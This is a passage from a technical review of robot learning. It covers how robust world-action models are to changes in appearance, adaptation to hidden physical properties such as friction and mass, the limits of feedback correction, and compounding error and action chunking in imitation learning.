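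To compare the two, the researchers assembled 290 sets of three frames. Two frames showed the robot and objects in identical positions but with different lighting, background or other visual conditions. The third showed the end of the same task in the ordinary scene. They measured the similarity of two frames' features a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

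which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For the frames with identical positions, the average was 0.904 with DINOv3 and 0.686 with the VAE. The researchers then asked whether the altered frame was closer to the ordinary frame with the same positions or to the one from the end of the task. DINOv3 gave the right answer in 95.2% of the sets. The VAE was right in 60.0%, not much better than a coin toss. With its features, a change of lighting can outweigh the difference between a task that has just begun and one that is finished.

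### Repairing the actions without repairing the video

Wang and colleagues' fix is a model called ST-WAM, which learns during training to predict the future both as compressed video and as DINOv3 features. It also selects the parts of four recent frames that are relevant to the current scene and instruction. At run time, it skips both predictions and produces only actions, taking 24% longer than Fast-WAM.

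On LIBERO-Plus, ST-WAM succeeded in 72.8% of trials and Fast-WAM, an ordinary WAM, in 51.5%. The team then tested five tasks on a real arm, including hanging a mug and putting flowers in a vase. In the unaltered scene, Fast-WAM succeeded in 64.7% of trials and the VLA π0 in 47.3%. When the team altered the background, the light, the look of the objects or all three, Fast-WAM fell to 25.8%, below π0 at 32.8%, while ST-WAM succeeded in 61.5%.

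Yan and colleagues' Robust-WAM is a smaller addition to an existing WAM. It makes the part of the network that produces actions also forecast a DINOv3 summary of each coming frame. If q is the forecast and z is the summary of the frame that really came next, training adds a penalty proportional to

1 − cos(q, z)

On LIBERO-Plus this raised Fast-WAM from 49.7% to 58.9% and GE-Act, which was already strong, from 78.0% to 80.9%.

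Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, changed only the training images. In half of the samples, they covered parts of the camera images with the outlines of everyday objects and with artificial patterns. The model still had to produce the right actions and predict future images with nothing covered. A policy that relies on the look of the whole table does badly in this training because much of the table is often hidden. In RoboTwin scenes with unseen backgrounds, covering images from all three cameras raised success from 7.6% to 58.1%, with no extra computation at run time. When only one camera's images were covered, success reached 53.4% with the same varied shapes and 27.4% with plain rectangles.

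All three teams also ran their methods on real robots:

| Method | Change to the real scene | Success before | Success after | Unaltered scene, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WAM | Background, light, look of objects, or all three | 25.8% | 61.5% | 64.7%, 79.3% |
| Robust-WAM | Purple or cyan light | 57.3% | 80.0% | 80.0%, 82.7% |
| Covered training images | Two new tabletops, dim light or extra objects | 15.3% | 68.0% | 80.7%, 86.0% |

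The rows can't be used to rank the methods, since the robots, tasks and changes all differ. In each row, though, most of the gain came in the altered scenes. On a blue tabletop, the robot in Ding and colleagues' test succeeded once in 150 attempts before the repair and in 78% of attempts afterwards. With extra objects on the table, its success rate rose only from 49.3% to 56.0%.

### Cameras and starting poses

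These repairs mainly target changes in appearance, and their results on changes in geometry are mixed. With Robust-WAM's addition, Fast-WAM still succeeds in only 28.7% of the moved-camera trials on LIBERO-Plus, and its score with a changed starting pose falls slightly, from 44.4% to 43.4%. ST-WAM does better, at 55.4% and 60.1% respectively, but π0.5 scores higher on both.

A different team has since reached much higher scores with a WAM. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EffectWAM*, report 91.7% with a moved camera, 91.4% with a changed starting pose and 93.1% on LIBERO-Plus overall. Their model predicts the change in a scene instead of its future appearance. If z₀ stands for the features of the current picture and z_k for those of a later one, the target is

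e_k = (z_k − z₀) / √2

If a red tablecloth added the same amount, b, to the features of every picture, subtraction would remove its effect: (z_k + b) − (z₀ + b) = z_k − z₀. Its effect on real features isn't this simple, but the subtraction should still remove some of what stays constant. Training also requires the model to infer from e_k how far the robot's hand moved and whether its gripper opened or closed. When the camera's position is known, the model uses it to separate the camera's motion from changes in the scene.

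This suggests that WAMs can cope with altered geometry, but it doesn't show which factor is responsible. The developers pretrained EffectWAM on more than 20,000 hours of recordings of robots and people, drawn from 34 sources with many camera arrangements. Another heavily developed WAM, InternW0-Δ, scores 92.8% on LIBERO-Plus. The 0.3-point difference amounts to about 30 of the 10,030 trials, which is within the margin of error.

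After training only on RoboTwin's clean scenes, EffectWAM succeeded in 74.2% of randomised scenes and Fast-WAM in 1.8%. Here too, the effects of design and data are hard to separate, and Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the two reinforce each other. Their model, CSWAM, gives Fast-WAM a history of features from a network trained on video. In the same test, that addition alone raised success from 1.8% to 9.4%, and 5,000 hours of robot pretraining alone raised it to 10.2%. Both together raised it to 45.2%.

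### Whether the predicted future or the choice of actions is at fault

A world action model (WAM) can fail by predicting the wrong future, or by predicting a reasonable one and then choosing actions that don't produce it. Most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in the predicted video, which the arm then followed. If the same is true in altered scenes, wrong predictions should be the main cause of failure there.

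Many of these hallucinations seem harmless, judging by the published numbers. For the two models and three kinds of change that Wang and colleagues checked by hand, the LIBERO-Plus success rates average about 58%, but only 29% of the predictions they checked were free of clear hallucination. Even if all of those led to success, at least 28% of all runs must have succeeded after a hallucinated prediction, or about two in five of the runs with hallucinations. This is a rough estimate because it combines a small sample with scores from other evaluations. It is physically plausible, though, since a video that restores the old tablecloth can still show the hand moving to the right place.

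Fast-WAM is even stronger evidence that errors in the predicted video don't explain all of these failures. It generates no video at run time, so a wrong prediction can't mislead it, yet in tests by Ding and colleagues it succeeded in only 7.6% of trials with unseen backgrounds. They also tested two versions trained on the same demonstrations that connect actions more closely to the future. The version that models video and actions jointly succeeded in 11.0% of trials, and the version that infers actions from the future, as an inverse model does, succeeded in 16.4%. Closer links to the future helped a little, although each figure comes from a single training run. Covering parts of one camera's picture during training raised success much more, to 53.4% for Fast-WAM, 65.0% for the joint version and 63.8% for the inverse version.

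If one change to the input pictures repairs all three designs, their shared fault probably lies in how the network interprets the current picture, before it predicts a future or chooses an action. Another experiment by Ding and colleagues supports this. They redrew 100 simulated moments with different table and wall textures and measured how much the chosen actions changed. The robot and the objects had not moved, so ideally the actions would have stayed the same. Across 13 versions of the model, each trained differently, the versions whose actions changed less generally succeeded more often with unseen backgrounds (correlation −0.97).

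Generating video of the future at run time seems to help with some changes and hurt with others. On LIBERO-Plus, the version of Fast-WAM that generates video and actions together scores 59.0%, compared with 51.5% for the ordinary version. It does much better with a moved camera (34.0% vs. 16.4%) and reworded instructions (88.9% vs. 68.9%), but worse with altered backgrounds (44.9% vs. 53.7%) and slightly worse with noise. These results are consistent with predictions being useful until unfamiliar pixels corrupt them.

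The clearest evidence that prediction itself helps comes from experiments that change only what the model has to predict during training. When Wang and colleagues kept ST-WAM's additional network but stopped training it to predict future features, success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 72.8% to 62.9%. When Yan and colleagues had their model match a summary of the current frame instead of future frames, success fell from 58.9% to 52.7%. Learning to predict therefore raised success by roughly 6 to 10 points in these tests. Both models were still learning to predict video, so the tests measure the benefit of adding a better kind of prediction to a WAM, not the full difference between a WAM and a VLA. The gain is also far smaller than the 90-point difference between Fast-WAM trained with and without randomised scenes.

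Replacing the predicted frames with real ones of the task succeeding in the altered scene would locate the fault more directly. If the robot then succeeded, bad prediction would explain the original failure. If it still failed, the problem would be in how the robot interprets the frames or turns them into actions, and a better video model alone wouldn't fix it.

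## Whether a robot can adapt to physical changes it cannot see

A robot that interprets every image correctly can still misjudge a box that is heavier than it looks. LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus never alter mass or friction, so *RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies in RoboTwin scenes that randomly varied 13 more settings, including friction, centre of mass, joint damping, and object masses from an eighth to four times the usual value. Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 91.8% to 44.2% and π0.5's from 76.8% to 31.6%, while the other three policies scored between 37% and 40%. An automatic planner had already completed each test, so none was impossible.

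However, the 13 settings also include the camera's position, the table's height and tilt, and the size of the objects. Moving the camera alone can eliminate most of a policy's successes, so physical changes the robot cannot see probably account for only part of the drop.

### Why one picture is not enough

A picture doesn't show how slippery a table is, whether a closed carton is empty or full, or whether a weight taped inside one end of the carton has moved its centre of mass, the point at which it balances. A still picture shows where the robot's hand is but not how long the hand will take to respond to the next command.

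A robot can estimate an object's mass from images alone only by assuming a link between appearance and weight, such as a known density, according to the survey *Estimation and Exploitation of Objects' Inertial Parameters in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation* (2019). That assumption fails for a hollow block. Lian, Yu and Zhang (2026) make the same argument in *Reflective VLA* about camera position, calibration and motor errors. Many combinations of these fit the same frame, so a policy that receives only one frame tends to learn actions that suit the robots in its training data.

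### Inferring the hidden value from motion

The robot can get the missing information by acting and comparing the result with what it expected. Let ξ stand for the hidden physical values, and H for a record of observations o, actions a and the observations o′ that followed. Then, if each result depends only on the observation before it, the action and ξ,

P(ξ | H) ∝ P(ξ) × P(o′₁ | o₁, a₁, ξ) × P(o′₂ | o₂, a₂, ξ) × …

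Each candidate value of ξ starts with some probability, and gains or loses with every action according to how well it predicted the result.

Suppose the robot considers friction coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2 equally likely. It gives the box a gentle shove at 0.2 m/s, which should move it 0.5 cm in the first case and 1.0 cm in the second. The camera measures 1.0 cm, with a typical error s of 0.5 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve, each candidate's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to

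exp( −(measured − predicted)² / 2s² )

After one shove, the slippery table is only 1.6 times as likely as the other table. If four more shoves give the same measurement, the odds rise to 11 to 1. A single shove at 0.5 m/s would have shown which table it was, because the two predictions differ by 3.2 cm at that speed. But on the slippery table, that shove would have sent the box past the mark.

A robot's record of its actions has to include their results. Lian and colleagues gave a VLA a short history of observations, actions and results, which raised its success on LIBERO-Plus by 5.4 points compared with the same VLA without one. Tests with the results removed from the history showed that the gain came from the results and not just from a longer input. LIBERO-Plus doesn't change the physics, so the experiment tests the principle only on easier cases, such as a moved camera.

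Some actions also can't separate one hidden property from another. Song and Boularias (2020), in *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties*, had a robot poke unknown objects slowly across a table. In a slow push, the robot works mainly against friction, which is proportional to the object's mass times its friction coefficient. A 0.5 kg box with a coefficient of 0.4 therefore resists exactly as much as a 1 kg box with a coefficient of 0.2, and the robot can learn only the product of the two values from its pokes. A free slide gives information about friction separately from mass, because its length depends only on the coefficient.

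### Estimating the physics from half a second of walking

A robot that is about to fall can't stop to run a series of experiments, so Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) trains a network in advance to estimate the physics from ordinary movement. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used RMA on a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, with two phases of training in simulation.

In the first phase, the simulator reveals the true physics as 17 numbers, which cover the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, friction and the height of the ground. One network compresses them to eight:

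z = enc(ξ)

A policy receives z along with the robot's joint readings and its previous action, and learns to walk by trial and error. The compression network and the policy train together, so the eight numbers in z come to contain whatever information is useful for walking, and none of them has to be the friction coefficient itself.

Nobody can supply ξ on a real robot, so in the second phase another network, φ, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

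ẑ = φ(last 50 states and actions)

φ is trained to minimise ‖ẑ − z‖², which is easy to compute because the simulator provides the true z. φ can estimate z because the difference between commanded and actual movement depends on the physics. For example, a loaded leg lags behind its target angle. While φ is being trained, the policy walks using φ's own estimates, including the poor early ones, so φ also learns from stumbles. On the real robot, the policy picks an action 100 times a second and φ updates its estimate 10 times a second.

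In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training ranges, RMA succeeded 73.5% of the time. A policy trained on the same varied physics but without any estimate of it succeeded 62.4% of the time, and one that received the true z succeeded 76.2% of the time. A policy that estimated the 17 physical values directly succeeded only 56.5% of the time, so the robot evidently didn't need to identify the physics exactly.

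Kumar and colleagues then wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic and had it walk across an oily sheet. It succeeded in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, two of the eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while it was on the oil. The robot also carried loads of up to 12 kg, although it had trained with at most 6 kg. With φ switched off, it rarely fell under the heaviest loads, but it didn't move forward. Most of these indoor tests had only five trials each. Sudden drops on stairs, or rocks that caught several legs at once, sometimes still made the robot fall.

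### Adding a correction to a frozen world model

RMA adapts a policy. A robot that plans with a world model has a different problem, because wrong predictions can make it rank its candidate actions in the wrong order. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows cases in which a model trained under the old physics gave a higher predicted score to the plan that did worse when carried out. The paper's method lets the model's predictor keep learning from the results of its actions. Over 500 simulated episodes, this cut prediction error by 83% on average and raised the best planning score from 0.267 to 0.678 on a scale from 0 to 1, though 500 episodes would be a lot to run on a real robot.

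Learning only the difference between the old physics and the new can take less data. In *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025) froze a world model trained in simulation and trained a small network to correct its predictions, using about 17 minutes of driving by a small real robot. In one test they reversed the robot's controls, and only the policy trained in the corrected model completed laps. They suspect so little data is enough only when the change in physics is simple.

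In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) adapted a robot's world model to physical changes using 24 camera frames. The robot arm pushes a box to a goal with its gripper closed. It plans one step at a time towards a goal picture, as in *V-JEPA 2*. The researchers either hid a weight in the box, so that a straight push turned it, or laid a cloth under half of its path, so that one side dragged. The cloth is visible to the cameras, so only the weight is hidden.

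The correction has two parts. Inside the frozen predictor, small added networks A adjust the intermediate values h, and another network R adjusts the predicted features ẑ at the end:

h′ = h + A(h)

z̃ = ẑ + R(ẑ)

A and R both start by adding zero, so the corrected model at first behaves just like the old one. The robot attempts the task three times while cameras record what happens. After each attempt, training adjusts A and then R to reduce the difference between the predicted features z̃ and the observed ones. The correction stays fixed after the third round of training. Training needs no score for the attempts and no information about what has changed.

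An attempt counted as successful if at least half the box crossed the goal marker and the box turned no more than about 25°. With the ordinary box, the frozen model succeeded in 85.3% of simulated runs and 86.7% of real ones. The table shows the results after the changes, with 150 simulated runs per method and 30 runs for each real experiment. LoRA is a common way to retrain a network by adding small adjustments to its weights.

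| Change | Frozen model | Whole predictor retrained | LoRA | Two-part correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weight, simulation | 0% | 28.0% | 32.7% | 56.7% |
| Hidden weight, real robot | 0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Uneven friction, real robot | 3.3% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

With the hidden weight, the real robot succeeded in 27 of 30 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 74% to 97%. Oddly, the method did much better on hardware than in simulation, where it had 75 frames to learn from. The simulated results varied considerably across three repetitions of the adaptation, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, so chance in the adaptation may explain part of the difference.

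The correction seems specific to the conditions it was trained in, rather than a general improvement in the model's physics. When Suliga and colleagues trained a correction on the ordinary box instead, it removed nearly as much prediction error, but the robot then succeeded with the weighted box only 6% of the time, compared with 72% for a correction trained on that box. Most of the error that training removed evidently had little to do with the weight. A correction learned in simulation never succeeded on the real robot. When the researchers removed the weight but left the correction in place, the robot succeeded 54.0% of the time in simulation, compared with 85.3% for the uncorrected model. A robot that handles a heavy box and then an ordinary one would need to detect the change and switch the correction off.

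### Adjusting the commands of a frozen policy

In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) also leave the policy unchanged and correct its commands before they reach the motors. They argue that when a motor weakens or an object is heavier than it looks, the planned movement is usually still right, but the robot fails to carry it out. If each command produces half the intended movement, the robot should send commands twice as large.

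RoboAda works this out from the robot's joint sensors. After each action chunk, an inverse model trained on the unaltered robot takes the motion that actually happened and returns the command ν that the unaltered robot would have needed to produce it. RoboAda compares ν with the command x that it really sent, and considers three explanations for each direction of movement:

- ν = x, meaning that nothing has changed
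- ν = ax + b, meaning that the robot scales every command by a and shifts it by b
- ν = ax + b(s), meaning that the shift depends on the robot's state s, as when a load appears only once the gripper closes

Each explanation has to predict the new values of ν before RoboAda uses them to refit a and b. Good predictions raise its weight w, so a flexible explanation can't win merely by fitting past noise. If p is the planned movement, RoboAda then sends

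the x that minimises Σ w × (predicted ν − p)²

averaged over the remaining uncertainty about a and b.

Suppose RoboAda gives equal weight to two explanations, that nothing has changed and that the robot moves half as far as commanded, with no uncertainty about a and b under either one. The best command is then 1.2p. It rises to about 1.7p if the weight on the second explanation rises to 0.9, and reaches 2p only when that weight is 1. In tests with weakened commands, the estimate of a reached the true value after four to six chunks of 16 steps each.

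The researchers tested five policies on LIBERO with 11 physical changes, including weaker commands, a softer controller, a six-step delay, weak joints and a hidden load of 35 newtons. Average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%. In a separate test, they made every movable object 100 times heavier without changing how it looked, and success rose from 59.0% to 72.4%. This increase in mass is less extreme than it sounds, because the median object in LIBERO normally weighs 23 grams and so weighed 2.3 kg in the test.

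The table gives success rates in percent, without and with RoboAda. The last two columns are from a different test, in which the researchers disturbed the commands either consistently or at random.

| Policy | 11 physical changes | Heavier objects | Consistent disturbance | Random disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 25.1 → 73.2 | 58.0 → 76.5 | 72.7 → 93.0 | 58.9 → 62.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 23.5 → 51.9 | 55.3 → 64.5 | 51.6 → 74.4 | 51.7 → 54.5 |
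| π0 | 28.8 → 55.7 | 60.3 → 73.8 | 43.5 → 83.0 | 46.0 → 54.3 |
| π0.5 | 35.0 → 71.2 | 63.0 → 72.0 | 64.0 → 88.2 | 62.0 → 67.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 26.8 → 62.3 | 58.5 → 75.0 | 48.6 → 87.0 | 45.3 → 53.2 |

RoboAda also beat seven other adaptation methods on Cosmos Policy, scoring 69.6% against 52.3% for the best of them. One was modelled on RMA and another on JEPA-TTT. But the RoboAda team had to rebuild all seven to work on a policy's commands, which most were not designed to do, so the comparison is weak evidence of how JEPA-TTT performs with a planner.

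### Why random disturbances are harder

Consistent disturbances greatly lowered the policies' success rates, and RoboAda recovered an average of 29 points. With zero-mean disturbances, which push equally often in every direction and so average out to zero, it gained fewer than 6.

Correcting for random errors makes a robot less accurate, because a random error gives no information about the next one. Suppose each movement has an independent random error with variance σ². If the robot subtracts the last error e₁ from its next command, that movement's total error is e₂ − e₁, which has variance 2σ², double what it would be without the correction. Subtracting the average of the last n errors gives a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), which is smaller for n > 1 but still larger than σ².

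RoboAda limits the damage by dividing its weight among the three explanations when none predicts well. On Cosmos Policy, using only the most flexible explanation cut success under random disturbances from 58.9% to 31.2%, while the weighted combination raised it to 62.8%.

When nothing is wrong, RoboAda lowers the policies' success rates by up to 4 points. In one comparison, Fast-WAM fell from 86.3% to 82.5% and π0.5 from 96.3% to 93.8%, while Cosmos Policy stayed at 95.0%. The inverse model makes errors even on an unaltered robot, and some of them probably end up in the commands. The drop can be larger on individual sets of tasks. With the heavier objects, π0.5 still succeeded in 96% of trials on LIBERO's spatial tasks without RoboAda, but in only 87% with it.

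### Evidence from real arms

All of RoboAda's tests were in simulation. The closest hardware evidence comes from *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), which also measured the difference between commanded and actual movement but used it to retrain a small add-on inside the policy. The tests used one new arm and one that had been in use for a year. Even the new arm's movements differed from its commands by 32.9% on the paper's scale, close to the older arm's 35.0%. Over four tasks with 25 trials each, the method raised π0.5's success rate from 43% to 76% on the new arm and π0's from 38% to 71% on the old one.

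Simpler corrections outside the policy were much less effective than the add-on. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the average error of the last chunk from the next chunk's commands, success in simulation fell from 41.7% to 23.6%. On the real arm, a standard control method that estimates disturbances and cancels them raised success on one task from 12 of 25 trials to 14, compared with 21 for the add-on. RoboAda's weighting is more careful than either method, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a real arm.

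### Changes that the correction cannot express

Each method can learn only changes that show up in its measurements and fit its formula. RoboAda would not detect the slippery table, because the hand would reach 0.5 m/s as commanded and the joint sensors would show no error, even though the box would slide twice as far as it should. RoboAda would respond to a heavy box that slowed the arm, but not to what the box did after leaving the hand. Suliga and colleagues' correction learns from camera images, so it could in principle learn the longer slide if the robot got another attempt.

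A correction may also be right but impossible to carry out. A robot that responds half as strongly as normal needs commands twice as large, and for the largest movements these can exceed what the controller accepts. At 200 times the normal mass, RoboAda raised Cosmos Policy's success rate only from 36.8% to 45.0%.

### Learning before the first serious mistake

All these methods need some movement before they can help. RoboAda sends the first chunk uncorrected, and Suliga and colleagues' robot makes three full attempts first. This delay does little harm when a robot nudges a box slowly and can try again. But the slide on the slippery table lasts a quarter of a second, half the history that RMA uses for one estimate, and if the box falls off the edge, the robot can't use what it learned from the slide to get it back.

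The robot can start with gentler actions, but these give less information. The five shoves at 0.2 m/s that established the friction with odds of 11 to 1 would move the box a total of about 5 cm on the slippery table, so a box 5 cm from the edge would reach it at about the time the robot became reasonably sure of the friction. The robot could shove the box back and forth instead, but it would then learn only about that patch of table.

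Song and Boularias dealt with a similar risk by accounting for the robot's remaining uncertainty when planning. Their robot has to slide a flat object partly over the table's edge to pick it up. Whether the object tips depends on how its mass is distributed, but slow pokes can't fully separate the effects of mass from those of friction. They keep many combinations of mass distribution and friction that fit the pokes, simulate each plan under all of them, and choose the plan most likely to succeed. This helps the robot avoid positions where the object would balance under one plausible combination but fall under another.

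## How much model error feedback can correct

Brooks's argument for frequent sensing depends on the robot's ability to correct a bad shove with another one, even if it never learns the friction. The sliding box example shows how wrong a model can be before such corrections stop working.

### Shoving the box again

Let k be the distance the box slides divided by the distance the model predicts. A model fitted to the first table uses a friction coefficient of 0.4, so on a table with friction coefficient μ, k = 0.4/μ, which is 1 on the first table and 2 on the slippery one. If the mark is a distance D away, one open-loop shove moves the box kD and misses by |1 − k|D.

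Now suppose the robot takes a new measurement after each shove and can shove from either side. Let e(n) be the distance still to go after n shoves, with a minus sign if the box is past the mark. The robot tries to move the box by e(n) but moves it k times as far, so

e(n+1) = e(n) − k e(n) = (1 − k) e(n)

The error shrinks when k is between 0 and 2, and grows when k is above 2. The table shows the distance still to go for a box that starts 3.2 cm short of the mark.

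| Friction coefficient | k | After 1 shove | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 cm | 0.8 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | −1.9 cm | 1.2 cm | −0.7 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 0.2 | 2 | −3.2 cm | 3.2 cm | −3.2 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 0.16 | 2.5 | −4.8 cm | 7.2 cm | −10.8 cm | 16.2 cm |

Feedback stops working at a friction coefficient of 0.2, the value for the slippery table. There, the box jumps from one side of the mark to the other forever. On anything more slippery, each correction leaves the box farther from the mark. This limit applies only to surfaces more slippery than the model expects. If the surface grips harder than expected, k is below 1 and the box gradually approaches the mark, however wrong the model is.

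The robot can widen the range by aiming for only a fraction g of the remaining distance:

e(n+1) = (1 − gk) e(n)

With g = ½, the error shrinks for any k between 0 and 4, and on the slippery table the first shove puts the box on the mark. But on the first table, where the model was right, the robot now needs two shoves instead of one to get within 1.1 cm. A robot that re-estimates the friction after the first shove can avoid this trade-off.

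### Delay, edges and contact

These results assume that each shove uses an up-to-date measurement. Suppose instead that the robot is always one picture behind, so that it chooses each shove from the error before the last one:

e(n+1) = e(n) − k e(n−1)

Even a perfect model fails when the robot acts on an outdated picture. The first shove puts the box on the mark, but the robot is still using the picture taken before that shove, so it pushes the box another 3.2 cm. It then overcorrects in the other direction and keeps repeating this cycle. The error shrinks only when k is between 0 and 1.

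A forward model can fix this. If the robot subtracts the predicted effect of its latest shove from the old measurement, the error again shrinks for any k between 0 and 2, though more slowly than without the delay. A robot with slow cameras or software therefore needs prediction to use feedback well.

Some mistakes also end the task. If the table ends 5 cm from the box's starting point, the first shove sends the box over the edge whenever k is above 1.56. If the hand can't reach the far side of the box, any overshoot is permanent, and feedback helps only when k is at most 1. Spilled water and crushed packaging can't be undone either.

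Contact can also change k during a movement. A hand moving through the air goes roughly where the robot sends it, so k is close to 1. Once the hand presses against a wall, it stops moving and k drops to 0. Repeating the command may then only increase the force on the wall.

### Learning to correct by imitation

The robot in this example always has the correct direction to push. A policy trained by imitation has to learn that direction from its demonstrations, and skilled demonstrators seldom go far off course. This makes the policy prone to compounding error, as Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*.

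A simple bound shows how much this can cost. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with a probability of at most ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and that in the worst case one mistake ruins every later step. Over T steps, the expected number of ruined steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

If a policy makes a mistake once every thousand steps on average and never recovers, a 250-step task will have about 31 ruined steps on average. If the policy recovers immediately from each mistake, the average falls to a quarter of a step.

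DAgger addresses the cause of the errors by having experts correct the policy's actions and then retraining it. After a few rounds, the training data include the policy's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. However, the robot has to make the mistakes first, and Vedder doubts that people can keep up the corrections for every new task.

### Why small errors can grow exponentially

The bound above counts mistakes, which makes sense for a chess move but not for the speed of a shove. A policy that shoves at 0.499 m/s instead of 0.5 has strictly speaking made a mistake, and it will make one like it at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this difference matters. With discrete actions, errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the task, as in the T² formula. With continuous actions,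 there are tasks on which the policy's error in use is at least proportional to

1.05^H × ε

until it reaches a ceiling. Here H is the number of steps and ε is the small error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own states. After 100 steps, which take four seconds at 25 actions a second, the factor is about 130. After 200 steps, it is about 17,000.

In the proof's tasks, disturbances die down both when the physical system is left alone and when the expert controls it, but the learner doesn't know the physics. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems, each with its own expert, so that either expert's corrections would destabilise the other system. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the two apart. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert, and a learner that tries to imitate the expert will amplify errors in one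 of them.

This worst-case result covers only smooth policies that choose an action from the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state. Expert recordings that are varied enough also avoid the problem. So does knowing the physics, because the learner can then rule out every policy that would destabilise the system. This is an argument for forward models, provided they are accurate.

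In a simulation of one such system, a policy trained by ordinary imitation drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and better still when it carried out actions in chunks of four or eight. But Simchowitz and colleagues found that sending no commands, or random ones, eventually beat every learned policy. The errors were larger at first, but the system damped them and nothing kept adding to them.

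### How acting blind can help

That result suggests a reason for action chunks that seems to contradict the case for frequent sensing. If a policy reacts badly to small deviations, it may do better to look less often and let the physical system absorb them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, turn this into a guarantee. It requires the system to damp small errors by itself at a fixed rate. If two copies of the system start in slightly different states, x and x′, and receive the same commands, the gap between them after t steps has to satisfy

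gap after t steps ≤ C ρᵗ × ‖x − x′‖

where ρ is a number below 1 and C allows for some growth at the start. (The full condition also limits the effect of differences in the commands.)

To see why chunks help, suppose that every time the policy plans, its reaction to an unfamiliar state can make an existing error up to four times larger, and that the system then shrinks the error by 20% a step. Over a chunk of ℓ actions, the error grows by a factor of at most

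4 × 0.8^ℓ

With one action per chunk, this factor is 3.2 and the error can grow exponentially. With seven actions it is 0.84, so the error shrinks. The required chunk length rises only with the logarithm of the policy's overreaction but depends heavily on the damping. If the system removes 5% of the error per step, the chunk has to be 28 actions long, and without damping no chunk length is enough.

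Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough action chunks, the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the policy's error on the expert's states, however long the task is. This guarantee requires the robot to carry out each chunk as planned, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts a long chunk but replans after every action.

Zhang and colleagues argue that many robot arms meet the damping condition because a fast, low-level controller pulls the hand towards its commanded position. The objects the arm handles may not meet it. If two identical boxes start 1 cm apart and get the same shove, friction stops them still 1 cm apart. The difference in position doesn't shrink, so ρ is 1 for the box even if it is well below 1 for the arm.

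When the physical system is unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn from expert recordings alone, so the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's executed actions but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings include the expert's recoveries. Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection. Some recordings have to stay free of noise, because otherwise the policy learns a slightly displaced version of the task. On a simulated running robot, training with enough noise worked about as well as methods that return to the expert repeatedly.

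### Whether the demonstrator's memory matters more

Zeng and colleagues explain the success of chunks differently. People who demonstrate a task remember what they have just done, so they might pause, try twice to line up a part and then go ahead. Most policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, which don't show whether a pause has just begun or is about to end. Executing a long chunk gets such a policy past the pause, but if it replans at every step, it may hover over the part until time runs out.

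They tested this on four simulated tasks in which the policies had to screw a leg into a table top, insert a gear, push a T-shaped block, and complete a series of kitchen chores. The policies received two frames and predicted 15 actions, then executed between 1 and 15 of them (the execution horizon) before receiving new frames. After training on human demonstrations, success was highest at intermediate horizons on every task. The researchers then replaced the human demonstrators with automatic experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe, and the best horizon fell to one action on all four tasks. When they gave the table-leg expert human-like habits, such as repeated attempts at alignment and pauses whose length was hidden from the policy, longer horizons were better again.

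Compounding error played a smaller part. With only 100 demonstrations of the table-leg task, even a policy that imitated the memoryless expert did best at a horizon of four, as expected from Zhang and colleagues' theory. With 200 or more, this advantage disappeared. Zeng and colleagues also ran three rounds of a DAgger variant in which an expert takes over shortly before a failure. This fixed missed insertions but hardly changed the best horizon. It did not fix the endless realignment, because the expert's corrections contained the same hidden pauses.

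They propose a longer memory as the remedy. On the table-leg task with human demonstrations, the best horizon was six actions with two frames of memory, but one or two actions with 16 or 20 frames. They repeated the test on two real tasks for a two-armed robot, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a bag barely larger than the paper. The table gives success rates over 20 trials each.

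| Frames of memory | Pill, looking every 2 actions | Every 4 | Every 8 | Paper, looking every 2 actions | Every 4 | Every 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

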